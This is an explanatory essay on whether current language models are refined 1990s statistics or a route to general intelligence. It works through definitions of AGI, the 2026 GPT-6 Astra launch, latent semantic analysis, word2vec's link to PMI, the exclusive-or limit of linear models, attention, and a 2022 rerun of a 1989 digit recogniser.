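# Is recent AI progress better pattern matching or a path to general intelligence?

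## What is claimed, and what machine learning could do in the 1990s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do, or quickly learn, the full range of mental tasks people can. Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems are a step towards it. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Sceptics think they use the kind of statistical methods that existed in the 1990s, with more data and faster computers. Others think these same methods, used in large enough models with further training, have produced systems that are beginning to reason.

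The dispute came to a head on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters pressed him, he softened the claim, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and saying people could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* adds that OpenAI made no such declaration on its launch page. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, had fewer reservations and wrote that "AGI has arrived".

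Several researchers outside the company disagreed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle test behind the launch's most striking score, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a quotation he supplied for OpenAI's launch page. But the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had muddied the debate by announcing AGI without defining it, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).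 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Two meanings of general intelligence

Marcus had a point about definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a definition by breadth, based on how much useful work a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead defines AGI by learning, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

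A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a company trained a system on ten thousand office tasks, with a million examples of each. The system might outperform people at most paid work but still need another million examples to learn a task outside that set. It would then meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. Conversely, a system could learn unfamiliar puzzles as fast as a person but know too little law or accounting to hold a job.

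Even "efficiently" can mean two things. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, ARC Prize counts the moves a player makes inside the game. Astra, in its best-performing set-up, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, also counts the data a system was trained on. He says in Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. By that measure, a model that has read trillions of words is a slow learner, however few moves it then makes. But people also bring a long evolutionary history to the puzzles, and there is no agreed way to count it.

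Both definitions have critics. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so OpenAI's threshold would shift with the labour market. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, objects to the word "general". In a conversation with James Manyika, he argues that human intelligence is specialised too, since a $30 gadget can beat people at chess (LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*).

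Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that standard, he says, AGI arrived with them. Huang's use of the term shows how loosely it can be defined. Earlier in 2026 he had already declared AGI achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could make a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reported.

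### Four claims that people run together

Whether AGI has arrived is a separate matter from whether current methods lead there, and Knoop's remark concerns only the first. On the second, the sceptical case consists of four claims:

- A: the methods are essentially those of the 1990s.
- B: the gains come from tuning systems to the datasets on which people score them.
- C: the systems match patterns and do not reason. Pattern matching here means answering from statistical similarity to training examples, without applying a rule that would hold for unfamiliar cases.
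- D: the systems are therefore not a path to general intelligence.

The "therefore" is weak because Claim A is about the method's age, which does not determine how far the method can go. Even Judea Pearl, a critic of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), has been impressed by its results. Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, largely for teaching machines to reason with probabilities. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that all the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting", but also that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. Since the method has already done more than its critics expected, it may do so again.

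Claim B is about measurement. If a laboratory reports the best of many attempts, the published score is too high, but the model may still be better than the one before it. Tuning might even lead to general intelligence as OpenAI defines it, because a system tuned to enough datasets that resemble paid work will be able to do a lot of paid work.

Claim C comes closest to implying D. A system that only matches patterns will fail on truly unfamiliar tasks, so it cannot meet ARC Prize's definition. It could still meet OpenAI's if most paid work is repetitive enough for a large store of patterns to cover it. A pattern matcher can also be one part of a larger system. LeCun describes systems in which a language model proposes many chains of reasoning and a second network rates them and picks the best. He calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models).

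Conversely, a system that uses new methods, has been scored honestly and can reason could still stop improving for lack of data, money or electricity, so each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The methods are those of the 1990s | A 1990s method comes close to today's results once it has today's data and computing power | The old method stays far behind with the same data and computing power |
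| B. The gains come from tuning to datasets | Scores fall on fresh questions of equal difficulty; older methods catch up when somebody tunes them as carefully | Scores hold on questions written after training ended; systems solve problems that had no known answer |
| C. The systems match patterns and do not reason | Accuracy falls when somebody changes the names, numbers or length of a familiar problem | Accuracy holds under such changes; systems work out a new rule from a few examples; researchers find a general procedure inside a network |
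| D. The systems are not a path to general intelligence | Certain abilities stay out of reach as models grow, until somebody adds a different kind of method | The same methods deliver those abilities one after another; a system built with them meets a definition stated in advance |

D is the hardest of these to test, because it sets no deadline and the laboratories keep changing what they build. For example, while playing the puzzle games, Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact symbolic shorthand it had devised. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI with symbolic models of the world. Someone who expected language models to succeed could also cite the notes as support. Anyone who asserts D therefore has to say beforehand which additions would still count as the same method.

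### How a network learns

Claim A is hard to judge without some idea of what the methods do. A neural network is a long formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in an image. The formula multiplies and adds them in successive layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces other numbers, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The multipliers are the network's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are close to the right ones on a collection of examples.

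The adjustment works by gradient descent. A loss function L gives a single number for how wrong the network is when its parameters have the values θ. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The computer moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step on batch after batch of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times, and no programmer writes a rule for recognising a 7.

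For a language model, the examples are stretches of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. To write text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

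A network with enough parameters can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore score it on a test set, a group of examples kept out of training. The score becomes unreliable if test questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers may also build many versions and keep the one with the best test score, or run one model many times and publish the best run. Claim B covers all three problems, but they are not equally serious. Contamination can make a score meaningless, while publishing the best run may inflate it by a point or two.

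### What existed by 2000, and what came later

A well-read student of machine learning in 2000 would have known most of the following:

- Backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient for every parameter in one backward pass through the layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986; earlier versions go back to the 1960s and 1970s.
- Convolutional networks, which slide one small set of parameters across a whole image. LeCun's group at Bell Labs read handwritten digits with them in 1989.
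- Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network from 1997 by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It reads a sequence step by step and has a memory cell that can hold on to information over long stretches.
- Support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the boundary with the widest margin. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the standard version in 1995.
- N-gram language models, which predict the next word from counts of how often it followed the previous one, two or three. Speech recognisers relied on them.
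- Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a 1990 method that finds word meanings by compressing a table of which words occur in which documents.
- TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in 1992. It improved by playing against itself and came close to the best human players, an early success for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards rather than from correct answers.

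Current systems still learn by gradient descent and backpropagation, and next-word prediction is the same task that n-gram models performed. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* traces the reliance on huge bodies of text back to the hidden Markov models of the 1980s, which were also a statistical technique for sequences. But the term "1990s AI" can mislead, because the same column shows that symbolic AI, in which people formulated the rules and the program searched among them, dominated from the 1970s to the 1990s. Claim A therefore holds, if at all, for the machine learning of that decade and not for what most AI courses then taught.

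Four developments came later. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once, made large networks practical. The turning point was 2012, when Hinton and two of his students used two GPUs to train a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, according to Axios. Training data grew to the scale of the web, roughly 20 to 30 trillion tokens by LeCun's estimate. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that compares each token directly with the others in the passage. An LSTM has to work through a text in order, but a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which suits GPUs. Finally, laboratories began using reinforcement learning on language models. At first people rated the models' answers. For programs and mathematics, an automatic check can often replace the human raters,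 and models trained this way learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made the best-known kind of argument for claim A in an exchange on the social network Mastodon. She wrote that deep learning techniques date from the 1980s, and that the new development in 2012 was the concentration of data and computing power in technology companies rather than any single idea. This history holds up well, and her point was about who controls the resources. But it doesn't cover the transformer or reinforcement learning on language models, which came after 2012. Whether those two are new methods or good engineering on top of old ones is partly a matter of taste. It is more useful to ask how much of the improvement disappears without them.

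### Who holds which claim

Claim B was voiced most loudly after the Astra launch. Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%, and a rival model's mathematics score fell from 87.8% to 78%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score.

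The same article cites an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored higher. These scores are decent evidence against a "generational leap" across the board, although an average can hide gains in particular areas. On software engineering tests, for example, the firm found that Astra used roughly a third of the tokens its predecessor did. The altered figures are evidence of careless reporting, but they do not show that OpenAI trained Astra to the tests.

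Marcus is the most persistent advocate of C, in a particular form. His 2023 essay *Happy Groundhog Day, The AI Edition* argues that the failures are old. Networks in the early 1990s had trouble with abstraction, silly errors and compositionality (working out a complex whole from its parts), and he saw all three problems in the language models of 2023. He wrote that anyone who hoped to reach AGI without solving such problems was "kidding themselves". This is D with a condition, because it allows that somebody could solve the problems. On the day Astra came out, he called it a genuine advance by several accounts and said the key question was how robust its symbolic world-modelling would prove.

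Hinton disagrees with C. In a 2023 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he accepted that language models only predict the next word, but argued that they have to understand the sentence to do it well. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues that prediction requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language makes everything else possible. Evidence from humans complicates this argument, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

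Both men do establish that a simple training task need not produce a simple mechanism. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a related point in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, where he says that AI is "grown, more than designed". If so, neither side can settle C from the training method. The laboratories do not deny that their systems are uneven. Some months before Astra, Brockman described the technology as "very jagged", superhuman at writing code but still unable to do some basic things that people can.

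Pearl's case for D is mathematical. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together in the data, but nobody can tell from the data alone which causes which, or what would happen if somebody moved the needle by hand. Answering questions about interventions requires a causal model, and he calls this "a mathematical fact, not opinion". He is right about a system that passively receives raw observations. Text is different because the people who wrote it have already put causal claims into it.

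Pearl accounts for this in a newer version of the argument, which New Savanna (2026) relays from a post on X. He argues that language models never see a hospital's treatment data, only what doctors wrote about it, so they learn from other people's understanding of disease. This objection is weaker than the first. It implies only that the models depend on what people have already worked out, and even that may not hold for systems that run their own code or experiments and observe the results. In 2018 Pearl proposed a fair test, which is whether a robot scientist could plan an experiment and find new answers to open scientific questions.

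LeCun holds D more firmly than anyone. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His favourite argument, most recently repeated in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), compares the data in text with the data a child sees. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

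The sums are right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are almost identical, while text is already condensed, and children born blind grow up with ordinary human intelligence. The conclusion also applies only to text, but current models train on images too. LeCun's answer to this is the stronger part of his case. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and he says that splitting video into tokens and predicting those does not work very well.

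LeCun's proposed replacement, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), leaves out the unpredictable detail and predicts only an abstract summary of what happens next. It is still a neural network that learns by prediction. LeCun was one of the main creators of the methods of the 1990s, and he does not object to them for being old.

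## Latent semantic analysis and its descendants

One popular version of claim A is that language models are 1990s linear algebra on a larger scale. Linear algebra is the mathematics of tables of numbers and how to multiply them, and nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is table multiplication. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is a good test of the claim because it dates from 1990 and consists almost entirely of linear algebra. Theorists have also connected its tables to the inner workings of current models.

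### How LSA works

LSA began as a way to search documents. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, noted that two people pick the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. A search program that matches words will therefore miss many relevant documents. Their method, with a weighting step that became standard later, has five steps:

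1. Count how often each word occurs in each document. This gives a table X with a row for every word and a column for every document.
2. Weight the counts, so that words found everywhere, such as "the", matter less than informative ones.
3. Split the table into three by singular value decomposition (SVD): X = T S D′. T has a row for each word and D a row for each document (the prime means that D is turned on its side). S holds the singular values, in order of size. Each singular value belongs to one pattern of words across documents, and its size measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for.
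4. Keep only the k largest singular values and set the rest to zero. Multiplying the three tables together again gives the best approximation to X that k patterns allow, in the sense of the smallest total squared error.
5. Compare words by the cosine of the angle between their rows in the table TS. For two rows a and b this is a·b / (|a||b|), where a·b multiplies the rows entry by entry and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means that the rows point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

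Suppose one document contains "car" and "engine", a second contains "automobile" and "engine", and a third contains "flower" and "petal". The table below gives the word counts, and then the same table rebuilt from the two largest singular values.

| Word | Counts in documents 1, 2, 3 | Rebuilt with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| car | 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| automobile | 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| engine | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
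| flower | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| petal | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

"Car" and "automobile" never appear in the same document, so their cosine starts at 0. The singular values are √3, √2 and 1. The pattern for √3 is the motoring vocabulary of documents 1 and 2, the pattern for √2 is the gardening vocabulary of document 3, and the pattern for 1 is the contrast between "car" and "automobile". In the space of these three patterns, "car" has the coordinates (0.71, 0, 0.71) and "automobile" has (0.71, 0, −0.71). Dropping the last coordinate makes them identical, so their cosine rises to 1. The cosine between "car" and "flower" stays at 0.

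LSA therefore relates the two words even though they never appear in the same document, because both occur with "engine". But the same step also raises the cosine between "car" and "engine" from 0.71 to 1, so LSA no longer distinguishes those two words. The cosine measures shared topic more than shared meaning. The result also depends heavily on k. With k = 3 nothing changes, and with k = 1 the flowers disappear altogether.

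Deerwester and colleagues chose k by trying several values. On a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts, average precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) rose from 0.25 with 10 patterns to 0.52 with 100, compared with 0.45 for plain word matching. On 1,460 abstracts from information science, LSA and word matching both scored 0.11. They called these results "modestly encouraging" and warned that the medical collection was probably unusually easy to separate by topic. They had also left out the weighting step and other standard refinements to test the decomposition by itself.

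### A score to match human test-takers

LSA became famous for a vocabulary test. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied it to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, cut into 30,473 passages. Their weighting replaced each count by

ln(1 + count) / entropy of the word

The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in a given passage. It is high for a word that occurs evenly throughout the encyclopedia, and zero for a word confined to one passage. Landauer and Dumais kept only words that appeared in at least two passages, which also avoids dividing by zero. They then reduced the table to 300 patterns, which they called dimensions.

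The test was 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), each with four possible answers. LSA picked the answer whose vector (its row of 300 numbers) had the highest cosine with that of the question word. It scored 64.4%. Applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges averaged 64.5%, a score that Landauer and Dumais had heard was good enough for admission to many universities. LSA's errors were also somewhat similar to the applicants', since on a typical question its cosines for the three wrong options had a correlation of 0.44 with how often people chose them.

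Most of this performance came from truncation. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5% with 300 dimensions but only 13% with two or three. With the full table it scored 16%, apparently also corrected for guessing. Landauer and Dumais concluded that fitting the data into fewer dimensions forces LSA to make indirect inferences like the one about cars. They estimated that LSA's vocabulary grew about as much per paragraph as a schoolchild's, mostly through such inferences.

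The match with humans is less exact than it looks. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy* that 80 questions are a small sample. A system that would get 64% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 54% to 75% on a test of that length. Landauer and Dumais also used the test itself to find the best number of dimensions, and acknowledged that chance had raised their score somewhat as a result. But scores were close to the maximum over a fairly broad range around 300 dimensions, so luck cannot explain much of the result.

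The more important difference is that an applicant who scored 64% could also read a newspaper and write a letter. LSA could do neither, because it treated each passage as a bag of words and ignored their order. So in 1997 a program matched human test-takers without most of the abilities the test was supposed to indicate, which is a reason for caution about human-level scores today. The result is also awkward for some sceptics, because it showed that counting words recovers much more of their meaning than most linguists would have expected.

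### word2vec and the hidden table

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, chosen so that similar words have similar numbers. LSA's rows are also embeddings, but word2vec learns its embeddings without building a table of counts. It goes through a text word by word and adjusts its numbers by gradient descent, as neural networks do.

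In the program's most popular version, every word w has one vector, and every context word c (a word that occurs within a few places of w) has another. For each pair found in the text, training raises the product w·c. It also draws k context words at random (this k is unrelated to the k in LSA) and lowers their products with w. The resulting vectors work well for analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is often "queen". Many people took this for a new kind of learning.

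The mathematics turned out to be familiar. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values of w·c the training aims at. Let a be the number of times w and c occur together. Let b be k times the number of times they would occur together by chance. Write x for w·c and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

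a ln σ(x) + b ln σ(−x)

It is largest where its slope, a σ(−x) − b σ(x), equals zero. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this happens when e^x = a/b, and therefore

w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose a text contains a million word pairs, with "snow" as the word in 1,000 of them and "ski" as the context word in 500. By chance, they would occur together 0.5 times. If they occur together 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is ln 100, or about 4.6. With k = 5, training pushes the product of the two vectors towards 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

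So word2vec, like LSA, splits a table into two smaller ones, but the table's columns are contexts instead of documents, and word2vec never actually builds it. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks had brought PMI into language processing in 1990, the year of the LSA paper. The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. With shorter vectors, word2vec can only approximate the table, and it gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas SVD weights all cells equally.

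That difference affects some tasks and not others. Levy and Goldberg trained both methods on the 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. For SVD, they used a PMI table with the negative values set to zero. SVD matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did on both datasets. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 63% right and SVD 45%.

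Other researchers had nevertheless reported that word2vec beat the counting methods in almost every comparison. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), attributed this to adjustments that word2vec's designers had already tuned, some of which their papers barely mentioned. Word2vec gives nearby context words more weight than distant ones and randomly drops some occurrences of very frequent words. Another adjustment raises the context counts to the power 0.75, which reduces PMI's bias toward rare words. None of these depends on a neural network, so Levy and colleagues added them to the counting methods and tested 672 combinations in all on eight datasets.

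The smoothing alone raised the counting method's scores by more than three points per task on average. SVD and word2vec both had an average correlation of about 0.63 with human judgements of word similarity, over six datasets and with a window of two words on each side. Their settings were chosen on one half of each dataset and tested on the other. Multiplying the word vectors by the singular values, as LSA's textbook recipe does in step 5 above, lowered SVD's scores by six to ten points compared with leaving the singular values out.

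Word2vec kept two advantages. It scored 64% on the grammatical analogies, against 54% for the best counting method, and it was practical on a larger scale. When Levy and colleagues moved to a collection of 10.5 billion words, the counting methods used too much memory to run efficiently, while word2vec took about half a day for each combination of settings. On word similarity, though, claim A passes the test described earlier, because the 1990 method caught up with word2vec when both had the same text and equally careful settings.

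### The same statistics inside large models

More recent theory extends the link to language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a 2025 result about embeddings with too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table. Write P_ij for the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j for their separate probabilities. The embeddings then capture the strongest patterns of a table with the entries

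M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

which are approximately the PMI values. This is LSA's truncation again, applied to a different table.

Karkada and colleagues used this to explain why the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle inside large language models. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so March and April are related in much the same way as September and October. For any table with that property, the strongest patterns are sine and cosine waves, which make a circle when plotted against each other. The predicted shapes closely matched both simple word embeddings and the internal vectors of a large language model. The shapes remained in word embeddings trained without any sentence that mentioned two months, because the time of year also affects how often many other words appear near each month.

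*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar explanation for analogies. It models each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by some factor. PMI takes logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each attribute becomes a separate direction in the embedding. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" then moves a word's vector along one of these directions.

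This is the best evidence for the sceptics' description of language models, because some of the most striking structure found inside them follows from counts of word pairs. But it concerns how the models arrange words, and a model must also use that arrangement. To answer "What month is five months after November?", it must move five places around the circle of months, and that addition doesn't come from the pair counts. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn such simple statistics first, and suggest that they then build more complicated computations on top.

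*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the table approach to the task that language models are trained on, with whole contexts as rows and possible next words as columns. The table records which words ever follow a context, but not their exact probabilities. The analysis assumes that training can freely set a separate vector for each context. That is reasonable in theory, but no computer could store such a table for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word contexts, and almost every long passage a user types is new. A language model therefore has to compute vectors for contexts it has never seen, which LSA can do only crudely.

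### Where the line breaks

LSA represents a new passage by adding the vectors of its words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore get the same vector, no matter how much text LSA has processed. Landauer and Dumais knew this and doubted that LSA in its existing form could account for the parts of grammar that depend on order and hierarchy.

Adding also mishandles negation. Suppose a program gives every word in a film review a score and calls the review favourable if the total is above some threshold. For "good" to fall above the threshold and "not good" below it, the score for "not" has to be negative. But for "bad" to fall below the threshold and "not bad" above it, the score for "not" has to be positive, so no set of scores can classify all four correctly.

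Logicians know this pattern as exclusive-or: the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear function of the inputs x and y has the form f(x, y) = px + qy + r, where p, q and r are fixed numbers. For every such function,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

because both sides equal p + q + 2r. Exclusive-or needs the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2, so no linear function can compute it.

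More layers don't help if they are all linear. Multiplying an input by table A and then by table B gives the same result as multiplying it once by the table BA, so even a hundred such layers can be replaced by one. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that extra linear layers change how training proceeds, but the finished network can still represent only linear functions. Landauer and Dumais described LSA itself as a linear network with a layer for words, a middle layer of a few hundred units and a layer for passages.

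A single non-linear step between the layers removes the limit. The usual choice is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The formula

max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs, which is exclusive-or. LSA does contain some non-linear steps, since its weighting takes a logarithm and the cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors. But these steps are the same whatever the data, and no amount of training can stack them into longer computations. They also can't bring back the word order, which was lost when LSA counted the words.

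### What attention adds

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, goes further, because it works out afresh for each text how strongly each word should affect the others. This operation is called attention, and its formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V hold these vectors for all the tokens, one per row, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores in a manageable range. For each token, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up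 to 1. The token's new vector is the average of the value vectors, weighted this way.

LSA gives each word a single vector, so the vector for "bank" is an average of its meanings and may resemble none of them. Deerwester and colleagues acknowledged this problem and had found no satisfactory way around it. Attention gives each occurrence of a word a vector that depends on the words around it. Suppose that a vector has only two numbers, one for money and one for rivers, and that "bank" starts at (0.5, 0.5). In "river bank", suppose the query of "bank" scores 2 against the key of "river" and 0 against its own key. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value of "river" is (0, 1) and the value of "bank" is (0.5, 0.5), the new vector for "bank" is (0.06, 0.94). In "savings bank", the same tables could produce (0.94, 0.06).

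Attention is nonlinear because the weights in its average depend on the text. LSA applies the same fixed tables to every passage. A transformer's learned tables are also fixed, but the model uses them to compute different weights for each text. This lets it use information that first appears in the prompt. If a user writes that the code for a locker is 4071 and asks for it three paragraphs later, the model can put nearly all the attention weight on "4071" and copy it. No table of word statistics could contain that answer, because nobody had written the fact down before.

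Like LSA, the attention formula alone does not account for word order, so transformers also receive information about each token's position. After each round of attention, a small network with a non-linear step processes each token's vector separately. The model repeats attention and this processing over dozens of layers, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. For example, an earlier layer can link "not" to "bad", and a later layer can use that result to classify the opinion of the film.

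This is the main reply to the argument that language models are "just linear algebra". Most of their arithmetic is linear, but they also depend on a small part that is not. If we removed the non-linear steps from a large transformer and froze its attention weights, all its layers would collapse into a single table. The score for each possible next word would be a sum of separate contributions, one from each earlier word in its position, so the model would have the same problem with "not bad". The reply shows that transformers can compute things that LSA cannot, but not that training leads them to compute anything we would call reasoning.

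### How much of claim A survives

Claim A holds up well for the meanings of single words. Researchers were applying both singular value decomposition and PMI to text by 1990, and computers could learn from raw text that cars resemble automobiles about two decades before word2vec appeared in 2013. Singular value decomposition and PMI together match word2vec on word similarity when the settings are the same, and traces of the same statistics are visible inside today's language models.

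Training LSA on the whole internet would improve its word vectors, but LSA would still represent "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. The method ignores word order, and more data or faster computers cannot change that.

However, LSA was only one part of 1990s machine learning. Networks trained by backpropagation learned exclusive-or in 1986. The LSTM of 1997 processed words in order, and its memory cell had gates that multiplied signals by input-dependent amounts, so even input-dependent weights are not entirely new. A sceptic who gives up the comparison with LSA can still argue that current models are the neural networks of that decade with attention, more data and faster chips. This version of claim A is more defensible, and the only way to test it is to run one of those old networks again with modern improvements.

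## A 1989 digit recogniser trained again in 2022

In March 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led the AI team at the carmaker Tesla, rebuilt the digit reader that LeCun's group had published in 1989 and tried to improve it with techniques developed since. He recalled in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) that he had wanted to know how much of the progress came from each of algorithms, data and computing power. He described the work on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) later turned it into a class exercise.

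The 1989 network read handwritten digits from zip codes, with each digit scaled to 16 × 16 grey pixels. It had four layers, about 1,000 units and 9,760 parameters. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on 2,007 others. Training took 23 passes through the examples and three days on a Sun workstation, after which the network misread 5.0% of the test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop's main processor, roughly 3,000 times faster. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was too small to use the GPU's full capacity.

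Karpathy's copy got 4.09% of the test digits wrong, compared with 5.0% for the original. It could not match the original exactly, because the 1989 images seem to be lost and the paper omits some details of how the network was connected. Karpathy instead used shrunken digits from MNIST, a larger collection that LeCun and others put together in the 1990s. He then took 4.09% as his baseline and added modern techniques one after another, keeping the same 7,291 examples and the same size of network.

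| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe, rebuilt | 23 | 4.09% |
| Loss of −ln p instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each parameter | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one dot | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, and max(0, z) as the non-linear step | 80 | 1.59% |

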